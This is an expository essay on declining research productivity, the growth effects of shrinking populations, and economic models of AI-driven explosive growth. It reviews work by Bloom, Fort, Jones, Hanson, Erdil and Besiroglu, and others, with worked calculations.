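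Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their late-1970s level. Two measures used to check that firms were not simply patenting trivia also rose relative to R&D. These were citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back part of the way. A firm that increased its R&D by 10% typically obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s.

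Patents also remained a good predictor of growth. Firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points more between 2012 and 2017. But the growth left over after accounting for patents rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about where it had started, so something other than a shortage of patents seems to have slowed these firms down.

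Fort and colleagues think earlier researchers looked at too few firms. Patents per dollar of R&D did fall among publicly traded companies, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers' share also fell, from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

One suggestion is that ideas may no longer spread as easily from the firm that has them to the rest of the economy. Asterisk makes a broader case against markets, citing research showing that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, while less productive firms have gained market share. Suppose each worker produces $100 of goods an hour at one firm and $200 at another. If the firms employ equal numbers of people, average output is $150 an hour. If the better firm's share of workers drops to 40%, the average falls to $140, although neither firm has become less productive.

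This is serious evidence against the claim that American firms are running out of ideas, but it conflicts with the results of Bloom and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. One reason is that the papers cover different periods. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the fall had happened within a few years of the start of the firm data, so a recent failure of markets cannot explain it.

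The other reason is that a steady supply of patents does not guarantee steady growth. Suppose that 100 researchers each add one idea a year to a stock of 5,000, so the stock grows 2% a year. Later, 300 researchers each add 1.5 ideas a year to a stock of 30,000, so it grows 1.5% a year. Growth has slowed even though there are three times as many researchers and each one produces more ideas.

Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A gives the number of new ideas per year, α × S^λ × A^(1−β). Existing knowledge helps researchers find new ideas if β is below 1 and hinders them if β is above 1. Rising patents per dollar are therefore hard to reconcile with a β of 3.4, but not with a β of 0.5. Steady percentage growth still needs more and more researchers as long as β is above zero.

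Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the number of new patents is different from the growth rate of the patent stock, but they reply that the country's total stock has grown faster over the period, with large swings. However, R&D spending roughly tripled. Research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense would have held constant only if the stock's growth rate had also roughly tripled, and Fort and colleagues do not claim that it did.

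Klüppel and Knott (2022), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, also found that research productivity at American firms declined from year to year, after allowing for existing knowledge and research labour. But they dispute the usual explanation, "fishing out", which is the theory that past discoveries leave fewer for those who come later. They estimated that firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock is larger, and found that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm had risen over time.

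### Do patents measure ideas?

Firms patent some inventions mainly to obstruct competitors and keep others secret. Patents granted to the American pharmaceutical industry have quadrupled since 1985, while the number of new medicines has risen by only 60%, according to an article in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat. The number of new medicines is the better measure of progress for patients. The article also argues that ideas now go out of date sooner, so firms spend more of their R&D on replacing old ones. If so, patents could multiply while the stock of useful knowledge grew slowly.

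The link between a firm's patents and its growth has not weakened, which Fort and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that patents have not become worse. This inference holds only if firms grow because their patents contain useful ideas. A patent can also raise a firm's sales by keeping rivals out of the market, which helps the owner without making the economy more productive. Patents would then predict growth at the firms that hold them while growth elsewhere suffered, which is roughly the pattern Fort and colleagues found.

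Stock prices provide more evidence, but it is ambiguous. According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the study found that the average patent now adds less to its owner's share price. The essay interprets this as a sign that markets have stopped rewarding good technology, but investors might equally have noticed that the average patent contains a less valuable idea.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a poor measure of research output because it reflects much besides ideas. Physical measures, such as crop yields, transistor density and years of life, are more convincing because they come closest to what people want from research. Nearly all of them show falling research productivity. But yields and survival also depend on whether farmers and doctors adopt what researchers discover. Chip density is the clearest case because manufacturers adopt improvements almost at once, so slow adoption can't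 easily explain the fall in research productivity there.

### Harder ideas and faster progress

Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that progress must therefore slow down. In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, he argues that people also get better at finding them, because they put more into research and do it more efficiently. The growth rate depends on the balance between these two effects. He thinks this balance explains only part of the slowdown of the past 50 years, and that over the long run growth has sped up.

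He is clearly right about the long run. If average annual income in a rich country was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had always grown 2% a year, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. Nobody could have lived on that, so growth must once have been much slower. Progress accelerated over those thousand years even though ideas were presumably getting harder to find then too.

In terms of the equation, progress accelerated because S grew faster and faster, as populations increased and a larger share of people had the education and time to invent things. There is less evidence in the recent data for Crawford's other reason for hope, more efficient research. When computers or better microscopes make researchers more efficient, measured research productivity rises, so the 41-fold fall already includes the effect of all the improvements in instruments since the 1930s. Without them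 the fall would presumably have been larger, but they did not make up for the growing difficulty of research. In the twentieth century, growth continued mostly because people did more research.

His argument therefore shows that progress need not slow as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort keeps growing, but it doesn't show that effort will keep growing.

### Too few researchers, or too little use of their ideas

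If Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause, human-driven progress is limited mainly by the supply of researchers. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, raising TFP growth from 1.25% to 2% a year and keeping it there would require research effort to grow 6.4% a year, doubling every 11 years. A rich country might manage that for a few decades by moving people into research from other jobs, but the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. After that, the pace of progress depends on population growth, or on AI that adds to the research workforce.

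The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws out the contrast. If Bloom and colleagues are right, then adding researchers, human or artificial, is the way to speed up growth. If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacle may lie elsewhere, and a larger research workforce could produce ideas that still go unused. (Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the group.)

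The second possibility is more encouraging for people without advanced AI, because they could speed up progress without finding more researchers. Suppose that spreading the best existing methods to every firm would raise output by half. If this took 25 years, it would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth, enough to double the current rate of TFP growth. But once every firm had caught up, growth would again depend on new ideas.

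The gain would last only if β were much lower than the usual estimates. With a β of 0.5, today's growth in research effort should yield TFP growth of 6% a year, which would mean the economy is wasting most of that potential growth. American TFP has never sustained growth near that rate, even in decades when new technology spread quickly, so a β that low is hard to believe. More likely, ideas have become harder to find since the 1930s, and firms have also made poorer use of them since about 2000.

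Nobody has yet established why each advance takes more researchers than the last. Asterisk lists market power, regulation and poor judgement by investors as possible causes, and each would need a different remedy.

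## What happens if the number of researchers stops growing?

Once the share of people who do research stops rising, the number of researchers depends on the size of the population, which may soon shrink. Growth models normally assume a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) assumed a shrinking one in the two main families of models in which ideas drive growth, and found that technology levels off in both.

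### The empty planet and the expanding cosmos

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets everyone produce ideas, so research effort rises and falls with the population. Even in Romer's model, the more optimistic of the two, a shrinking population brings growth to an end. If the population falls by a fraction η each year, the growth rate of technology falls by the same fraction, and technology approaches a ceiling:

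A* = A₀ × e^(g/η)

Here A₀ is today's level of technology and g is today's growth rate. If technology is now growing 1% a year and the population falls 1% a year, the ceiling is e (about 2.7) times today's level.

If the research workforce shrinks at a steady rate, the total amount of research it will ever do is finite, which puts a ceiling on progress. A workforce that shrinks 1% a year will do only as much work in all future years as today's workforce would do in 100 years. There is no such limit if the workforce stays the same size.

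The ceiling is lower if ideas also get harder to find. In the semi-endogenous model it becomes

A* = A₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where β measures how much harder ideas become to find and λ allows for duplicated research. With the same 1% rates and estimates of β and λ from Bloom and colleagues, Jones calculates that income per head would end up only 60–90% higher than today.

He calls this outcome the empty planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero. In the alternative, the expanding cosmos, population and income per head both grow exponentially for ever. Which outcome occurs in the model depends on whether fertility is above or below a threshold of slightly more than two children per woman. Couples have no reason to consider that threshold when deciding how many children to have.

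Progress is slow even in the expanding cosmos. In Jones's numerical example, income per head there grows 0.43% a year, so it doubles about every 160 years.

In these models, people never lose knowledge they already have. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years of isolation and that the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. But if knowledge did decay at a steady rate, living standards would fall in a shrinking population.

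### How soon the population could peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN estimates an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. More than half of all countries already have fertility below 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run. The UN expects China's population to shrink from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

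These are still the UN's latest projections, because budget cuts have delayed the next edition to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The UN's forecasting record is good. In 1984 it predicted to within a few months when the world's population would reach eight billion.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author expect world population to peak much earlier, at 9 billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026) in the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻). They think global fertility may fall below replacement in 2026, ten years earlier than the UN projects. They looked for a country whose fertility had clearly stabilized and found none. Fertility is now also falling quickly in poor countries, where higher birth rates were supposed to offset the shortage of births in rich ones.

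The world has roughly ten million researchers, about 1.2 for every thousand people. UNESCO, which converts part-time work into full-time equivalents, counted about 8.9 million in 2018, nearly 14% more than in 2014. The research workforce was therefore still growing more than 3% a year when many countries' populations had already peaked. The number of researchers can keep growing while the population falls, but only if the share of people who do research rises fast enough to offset the decline.

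### A century with and without more researchers

The three cases below are original calculations, not published forecasts. They apply Jones's formulas to the values used earlier for the idea production function: β = 2.4, λ = 3/4 and initial technology growth of 1.25% a year.

If the number of researchers keeps growing 4% a year, technology keeps growing 1.25% a year. After a century it has risen by a factor of e^(0.0125 × 100), or 3.5.

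If the number stays constant, each improvement makes the next one harder and nothing compensates:

A/A₀ = (1 + βgt)^(1/β) = (1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × 100)^(1/2.4) = 4^(1/2.4) ≈ 1.8

If the number falls 1% a year, the formula is

A/A₀ = [1 + (βg/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

The first fraction is 0.03/0.0075 = 4. After 100 years the second bracket is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 0.53, so technology has risen by a factor of (1 + 4 × 0.53)^(1/2.4), or about 1.6. As t grows, the second bracket approaches 1 and technology approaches 5^(1/2.4), or 1.96, times its present level, so it never doubles.

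Over the first century, most of the lost progress comes from the end of growth in the number of researchers. Cutting that growth from 4% to zero reduces the century's progress from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold, and a steady decline in researchers reduces it only a little further. The difference between a constant workforce and a shrinking one matters more later. A constant workforce would double technology after about 143 years and again some 750 years after that, while the shrinking one would never double it.

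The same equation gives the cost of fitting the 3.5-fold century into a decade. Suppose the world multiplied its effective researchers by M overnight and kept them at that number for ten years. Then

(1 + βg × M^λ × 10)^(1/β) = 3.49

Raising both sides to the power 2.4 gives 1 + 0.3 × M^0.75 = 20.1, so M^0.75 is about 63.6 and M is about 254. Multiplying today's ten million researchers by 254 gives about 2.5 billion, nearly a third of everyone alive. If they all worked from the start, technology would improve by 56% in the first year but by only about 4% in the tenth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a larger increase, about 600-fold, because it assumes research effort builds up over the decade, so most of the extra researchers arrive late.

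The results depend on β, which nobody knows precisely. The table keeps λ at 3/4, initial growth at 1.25%, and the target for the compressed century at 3.5-fold.

| β | Technology after 100 years, constant researchers | After 100 years, falling 1% a year | Ceiling if the fall continues | Researchers needed at once for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.4 times | 33 times today's |
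| 2 | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 159 times |
| 2.4 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.96 times | 254 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 532 times |

The claim that technology never doubles already fails at β = 2, but the slowdown is much less sensitive to β. Even at β = 0.5, which is low enough to fit the rise in patents per dollar that Fort and colleagues found, a century with a constant workforce brings less progress than a century at today's rate. Governments could also come nowhere near recruiting thirty-three times as many researchers in a few years.

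### Where more researchers could come from

The most obvious remedy is to put a larger share of people into research. South Korea has about nine researchers per thousand people. If the rest of the world reached that level while its population stayed constant, the research workforce could keep growing 4% a year for about half a century. If it then stopped growing, technology would be 2.7 times its present level after a hundred years, compared with 1.8 times if the workforce stayed constant throughout.

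That is a large gain, but it raises growth only temporarily. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with machinery, saving and research spending as well as researchers. In the model, a larger share of people in research, higher saving and more efficient research all raise the level of output and speed up growth for a while. None of them changes the long-run growth rate, which depends on population growth and on how hard ideas are to find.

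New recruits may also be less able than existing researchers. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so average ability declines as the share of people doing research grows. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, attribute about half of the apparent duplication in research to this decline. The estimate λ = 3/4 already allows for the decline at past rates, but it might be too high if one person in a hundred did research.

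#### Missed talent

The objection about ability is weaker where able people never had the chance to become researchers. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children whose parents were in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Growing up near inventors made a child more likely to become one, often in the same field. The study uses the term "lost Einsteins" for people who could have made important inventions but lacked this kind of exposure. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors.

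Jones made a similar point about the whole world in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), where he asked how many great inventors humanity had missed among women and among people in China and India. India has fewer than 0.3 researchers per thousand people. At South Korea's rate, it would have about 13 million researchers, more than the whole world has now. China has already greatly expanded its research workforce, but its capacity to add more researchers will shrink with its population.

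In the worked example, quadrupling the number of researchers at once and then keeping it constant would raise the century's progress from 1.8-fold to about 2.6-fold. If the enlarged workforce instead shrank 1% a year, the ceiling on technology would be 2.8 times today's level, up from 1.96 times. This gain is larger than most policies could achieve, but it can't be repeated, because each missing inventor can be recruited only once. *Ultimate Resource Peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, similarly predicts that less discrimination and more attention to innovation will extend the era of rapid progress, but that growth in living standards will probably still decline eventually.

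#### Migration

Migration can move people to places where they have laboratories, colleagues and money, though it doesn't change the world's population. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied the chemists who fled Nazi Germany. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted, rather than from greater output by existing inventors. The émigrés therefore added more to invention than their own work, at least in the country that received them.

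The world's gain from migration is the host country's gain minus whatever the émigrés' home countries lose. That loss is small when a scientist would otherwise have been persecuted or had no laboratory, and larger when they leave a good university. Freer migration would raise the level of technology once, as people moved to places where they could do more. A country can also keep its research workforce growing for decades through immigration, but only while other countries still have researchers to send.

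#### Higher fertility

Higher fertility is the only one of the four remedies that could permanently raise the growth rate, but the effect is small. With the values above and a constant share of people in research, population growth of 1% a year would sustain technology growth of only 0.31% a year. The population would reach about 22 billion after a century. Keeping technology growth at today's 1.25% would require the population to grow 4% a year, or about fiftyfold in a century.

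A more modest aim would be to bring fertility back to replacement level. Progress would then continue slowly and indefinitely instead of approaching a permanent ceiling, but the difference this century would be small. Children born today will start research careers in the 2050s, and even if a research workforce shrinking 1% a year became constant immediately, the century's progress would rise only from 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold.

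Parents have children for their own reasons, without considering how those children's ideas may benefit strangers. Jones therefore finds that people have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants, which is an argument for subsidies. He also finds that society can wait too long to act. Once the stock of knowledge is very large relative to the population, one more person's ideas add too little to justify the resources needed to raise that person, and even the best policy then leads to the empty planet. In his example, this happens once TFP growth falls below about 0.1% a year. In the worked example above, with researchers declining 1% a year from now, growth would take about 160 years to fall that far, so this risk does not require urgent action this decade.

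It is unclear whether governments could raise fertility enough. According to the Philippine Star's *UN agency* (2026), the UN Population Fund's 2026 report puts global fertility at 2.2 births per woman and advises governments to adapt employment, care and migration policies rather than focus narrowly on birth rates.

### Could productivity outpace the decline?

In some models, income per head keeps rising as the population falls. Sasaki and Hoshida (2017) built one in which technology stops improving, yet people grow steadily richer because fewer of them share the same machines and buildings. Jones objects that the model assumes machines never wear out. If they do, capital per person keeps rising only if the population shrinks faster than the capital wears out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year, whereas capital typically wears out at 3–5% a year or more. Land and minerals do last, but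 Jones doubts that one person alone with a whole planet's resources would be extremely rich.

Better education is a more promising substitute for more researchers. If each generation of researchers were sufficiently more skilled than the last, total research effort could grow even as the number of researchers fell. Jones accepts that this is possible, but only if schooling keeps adding to skill in proportion to the skill people already have. Sixteen years of education would have to produce a bigger proportional gain for each new generation, and he knows of no evidence that it does. If schooling has diminishing returns, skill settles at a high but constant level. Better education would then be another one-off gain, unless people found a way to change researchers' abilities directly.

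Jones treats the empty planet as a possibility rather than a forecast. He lists three developments that could prevent it: AI that helps produce ideas, medicine that nearly eliminates death so that a population with few births can keep growing, and the spread of groups that have many children. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel, for example, have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. If such groups kept their high birth rates and most of their children stayed in the group, they would eventually make up most of the population. But that would take generations, and it would raise the number of researchers only if enough of those children went into research.

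### Hanson's innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that innovation will almost stop for centuries unless people build human-level AI first. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will grow for about 30 more years and then shrink with the population.

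To estimate how much innovation remains, he adds up everything the shrinking economy will ever produce, and works out how long a growing economy would take to produce the same amount. If the growing economy doubles every D years and the shrinking one halves every H years, the answer is

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

World output has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If fertility settled at 1.48 children per woman, the population would halve about every 60 years, and the entire decline would produce as much innovation as 43 years at the familiar pace. Adding the 30 years before the decline gives a total of about 73 years' worth. The total would be 92 years' worth at a fertility rate of 1.68 and 58 at a rate of 1.05.

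In the worked example, the number of researchers grows 4% a year for 30 years and then declines 1% a year, and the remaining progress amounts to about 84 years' worth at today's rate. This agrees well with Hanson's range but supports it only weakly, because both calculations assume that research shrinks in step with the population.

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson claimed that innovation "grinds to a halt". Readers objected that if the economy falls to half its peak, innovation should fall to half its peak rate, not to zero. Hanson replied that what matters is the ratio of new innovation to everything people have already achieved, which does approach zero. He is right about the growth rate, but inventions would keep arriving, as the readers said. A shrinking world would still improve its technology noticeably for the first several decades,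 so "pause" is a misleading word for that period.

Slower progress does harm if technology eventually hits a ceiling, because then no one ever lives at the higher levels. A delay alone need not leave anyone worse off. If there are half as many people and innovation takes twice as long, the same number of person-years still pass at each level of technology.

A more serious objection, from one commenter, is that innovation made population growth possible, rather than the reverse. The commenter thinks better institutions could produce more innovation even from a population a tenth of today's size. Causation has surely run in both directions. But in the worked example, a tenfold cut in researchers would at first reduce technology growth from 1.25% to 0.22% a year, so institutions would have to make each remaining researcher about ten times as effective to keep the old pace. Hanson notes that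 firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation, without much success.

Hanson's weakest assumption is that innovation must follow the size of the economy. Research effort has grown much faster than population for decades, and if the world employed researchers at South Korea's rate, it would have more than seven times as many. Adding those researchers could postpone the pause by about half a century. The timing of the population peak is also uncertain. Hanson's estimate of 30 years fits the forecast of a peak in 2056, but the UN's projections put the peak three decades later.

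The postponement matters to Hanson because he thinks people have less than a century's worth of innovation left in which to develop longer lives, artificial wombs or human-level AI, and to make them cheap enough for general use. He thinks AI will be hard to achieve in that time, and that policies to slow it down will make the deadline harder to meet.

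## Why do most projections of radical change depend on AI?

Most projections of radical change depend on AI because it is the only widely expected technology that would let people expand the research workforce without a larger population. The number of human researchers ultimately depends on the size of the population. If software could do the same work, the size of the research workforce would depend on how many computers people build. In models where growth comes from research, this change alone can turn a slowdown into explosive growth.

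### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Before economists took up the idea, the British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdid the cleverest person at every kind of thinking. Since designing machines is a kind of thinking, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and he expected someone to build it before the year 2000.

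The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this event in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought AI was one possible cause, but that biologists might instead improve the human brain, or people might work so closely with computers that the two together counted as superhuman. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier route.

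In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He also expected people to merge with their machines, so he did not sharply distinguish human progress from artificial progress.

All three relied on minds that surpass ours. Economists have since argued that machines able to do what people already do would be enough for very fast growth.

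### The feedback loop that broke

For most of history, better technology meant more food, so more children survived, and some of them had ideas that improved technology further. Davidson argues that this loop explains why growth accelerated. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%.

The loop broke around 1880, when families in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change economists call the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated but no longer led to larger populations. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating and settled at about 2% per person a year.

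The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from each other since about 10,000 BCE. By 1500, the regions that had started with more people had better technology, without exception. But most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution instead of a smooth acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to settle the matter. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of the loop to 12,000 years of output. It underestimates how quickly growth rose in the industrial revolution and overestimates growth since 1960. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, but Davidson rejects that forecast because the model assumes more output still produces more people.

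AI that could replace workers, researchers among them, would make that assumption true again in a different form. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas and produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derived the condition under which such a loop accelerates. In the notation used earlier for the idea production function, it is

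λ/β + d > 1

The first term, λ/β, measures how much technology improves for a given proportional increase in research effort. It is about 0.31 when λ is 3/4 and β is 2.4. The second term, d, measures how much output rises when people increase all the inputs they can buy more of. Doubling those inputs multiplies output by 2^d. At present people can buy more machines and buildings but not more workers, so d is about 0.3. The sum is about 0.6, and growth does not accelerate. If people could also buy AI workers, d would be close to 1, because doubling both the factories and their workers should double output, and the sum would be about 1.3.

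The condition already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Each advance lowers research productivity, but the loop continues because research effort grows faster than productivity falls.

AI workers would also have to be cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated, from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that hardware able to match it cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, output in their model grows 30% a year if people invest 20% of their income, even without technological progress. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, people would have to invest everything they produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that hardware loses its value slowly. If it lost 30% a year, the necessary rate of investment would double to 40%. The price of computing has been falling about tenfold every eight years, so the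 uncertainty affects when such growth could happen more than whether it could.

Davidson put the chance that AI able to do all human work would cause explosive growth at more than one in three. The same reasoning led to his other main finding, that stagnation is highly plausible. He is about 75% confident that semi-endogenous models explain the steady growth of the past century. In these models, economic growth slows as population growth slows if people remain the only researchers, but it could accelerate if AI systems join them. A forecaster who accepts these models therefore has little reason to expect growth to stay at 2%.

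### Why other inventions would not have the same effect

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that electricity, cars and computers did not raise the long-run growth rate, and that this should make anyone doubt that a given new technology will cause explosive growth. Cheap fusion reactors, to use their example, would be valuable, but people can already build more power stations whenever they want more energy. Labour is the one major input that people cannot increase by investing, so a technology that removed that limit would have much larger effects.

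Inventions that help researchers do not usually start a feedback loop either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier. This was in principle a feedback loop, but it ended almost at once because a better photocopier saves a researcher little more time than a good one. The same could be true of tool AI. If it made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, growth would rise only temporarily, as it would if governments doubled the number of researchers once.

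Restoring the original loop by having more children would probably not produce explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu considered a world in which the average woman has ten children who survive to adulthood. If generations are 28 years apart, population then grows almost 6% a year. They estimate that output grows about 1.5 times as fast as population in the long run, which gives roughly 9% a year, less than a third of the explosive rate. Most of that growth would come from more people producing the same things, so income per head would grow by less than 3% a year.

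This is a strong argument that human-driven growth can't be explosive, but it does not apply to the capability test. It also does not rule out technologies that increase the supply of skilled minds in some other way, which is what Vinge had in mind.

### A decade with AI researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a cautious scenario in which the number of effective researchers (people and machines, counted in units of one human researcher) grows about fivefold a year once AI matches human research effort. It grows this fast because each year AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient and computing power doubles. After ten years, the number has grown about ten million-fold.

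With λ at 3/4, fivefold growth in effort produces 3.3-fold growth in useful effort because some work is duplicated. With β at 2.4, the paper finds that TFP rises about 50-fold over the decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at 1.25% a year. Solving the same equation in continuous time gives about 33-fold, or 280 years. Technology would be improving 65% a year by then, so the difference amounts to about ten months of progress at that rate.

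Without AI researchers, technology would improve 1.13-fold in ten years. Changes in population would hardly affect this figure, although they matter a great deal over a century. The ten-year improvement would be 1.12-fold if the number of human researchers stopped growing and 1.11-fold if it fell 1% a year.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments, which adding AI researchers does not automatically supply. The paper suggests that wages make up about 70% of research spending, so physical inputs might account for the other 30%. The table shows what happens if those inputs don't grow at all. The last row uses a harsher assumption, mentioned in a footnote to the paper, that researchers first do the work that can proceed in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments. Under that assumption, each tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount to the speed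 of progress. The third and fourth rows are original calculations.

| Assumption | Technology after ten years | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | 1.13 times | 10 |
| AI researchers, physical inputs no obstacle | about 50 times | over 300 |
| AI researchers, physical inputs fixed | 8.4 times | 170 |
| AI researchers mostly waiting for experiments | 1.6 times | 38 |

The paper's main claim still holds if physical inputs are fixed. But if researchers have to wait for experiments, the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", according to a footnote. Making 38 years of progress in ten years would still be about four times as fast as today's pace.

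The paper gives three replies to the problem of experiments. With so much AI labour available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. In some fields they could use simulations instead. Fast fields such as mathematics could also make up for slow ones such as medicine. The third reply is the weakest because fields that advance quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as with the chips and haircuts described earlier, and the paper acknowledges this. The other two are plausible, but how much they help depends on the field. For example, a clinical trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, however good its design.

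### What if some tasks still need people?

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known economic objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first released in 2017. If every product requires some task that machines cannot do, that task eventually limits output, however cheap the other tasks become. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later developed this point, calling such tasks "weak links". In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because people keep doing the tasks that improve least.

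How much this matters depends on how many tasks still need people, and on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is higher, a shortage of one task is easier to offset with more of the others. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how far output could rise if AI did every task that didn't need people, at almost no cost, and people moved into the remaining tasks.

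| Tasks that still need people | Output gain if σ is 1/3 | Output gain if σ is about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 times | 128 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 5% | 89 times | 36,000 times |

They consider the middle column pessimistic. Even there, the gains would be huge, though they would happen only once, and growth would be explosive if they arrived quickly enough. An eightfold rise over about eight years requires 30% annual growth, but over 30 years it requires only 7%. Davidson similarly replies that AI might cause a large temporary boost even if some tasks can never be automated. The figures are upper limits because they are based on AI being able to do unlimited amounts of the automated work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

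The same formula gives a more demanding result for research. By the earlier calculation, a century of progress in a decade would take about 254 times today's research effort. If σ is 1/3, AI would have to do more than 97% of research tasks to make that possible. If σ is 0.61, a value that another study uses for research on AI itself, just under 90% would be enough. So if the remaining work were hard to do without, AI could take over most of a scientist's work and the world would still fall far short of a century of progress in a decade.

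Some tasks may stay with people because customers prefer a human to do them. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences apply to 5–10% of today's tasks. These preferences matter much less in research, since few patients care who discovered their medicine.

### Is thinking the main constraint?

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who has written several critiques of the intelligence explosion, argues in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) that people achieve so much mainly because of their tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge. Human abilities have grown enormously since the Stone Age even though human brains have barely changed. In his view, limited intelligence is one of many bottlenecks, and the others would remain if it were removed.

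This objection is strong against Good's argument, in which one very clever machine outpaces everyone. It is weaker against the economic argument, which does not require anyone to become cleverer. Technology advanced while human brains stayed the same partly because the population kept growing, and AI would again add more workers. Those workers would also have to build and operate the tools that Vinding emphasises, so the economic argument needs capable robots as well as capable software.

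Other inputs could still run short. Erdil and Besiroglu looked at land and energy and found room for output on Earth to grow about a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency, which would take some 18 years at 30% a year. They saw regulation as a more plausible obstacle, which Benjamin Jones had also raised in his review of Davidson's report. They judged it unlikely (a probability of 10% to 33%) to prevent explosive growth, because whoever chose not to regulate would gain so much. After weighing nine objections, they concluded that explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI able to do most human work arrives this century.

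In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises a different step, the assumption that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. He thinks believers in an intelligence explosion have given too little evidence for such a strong claim. Good ideas get harder to find in AI research too. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

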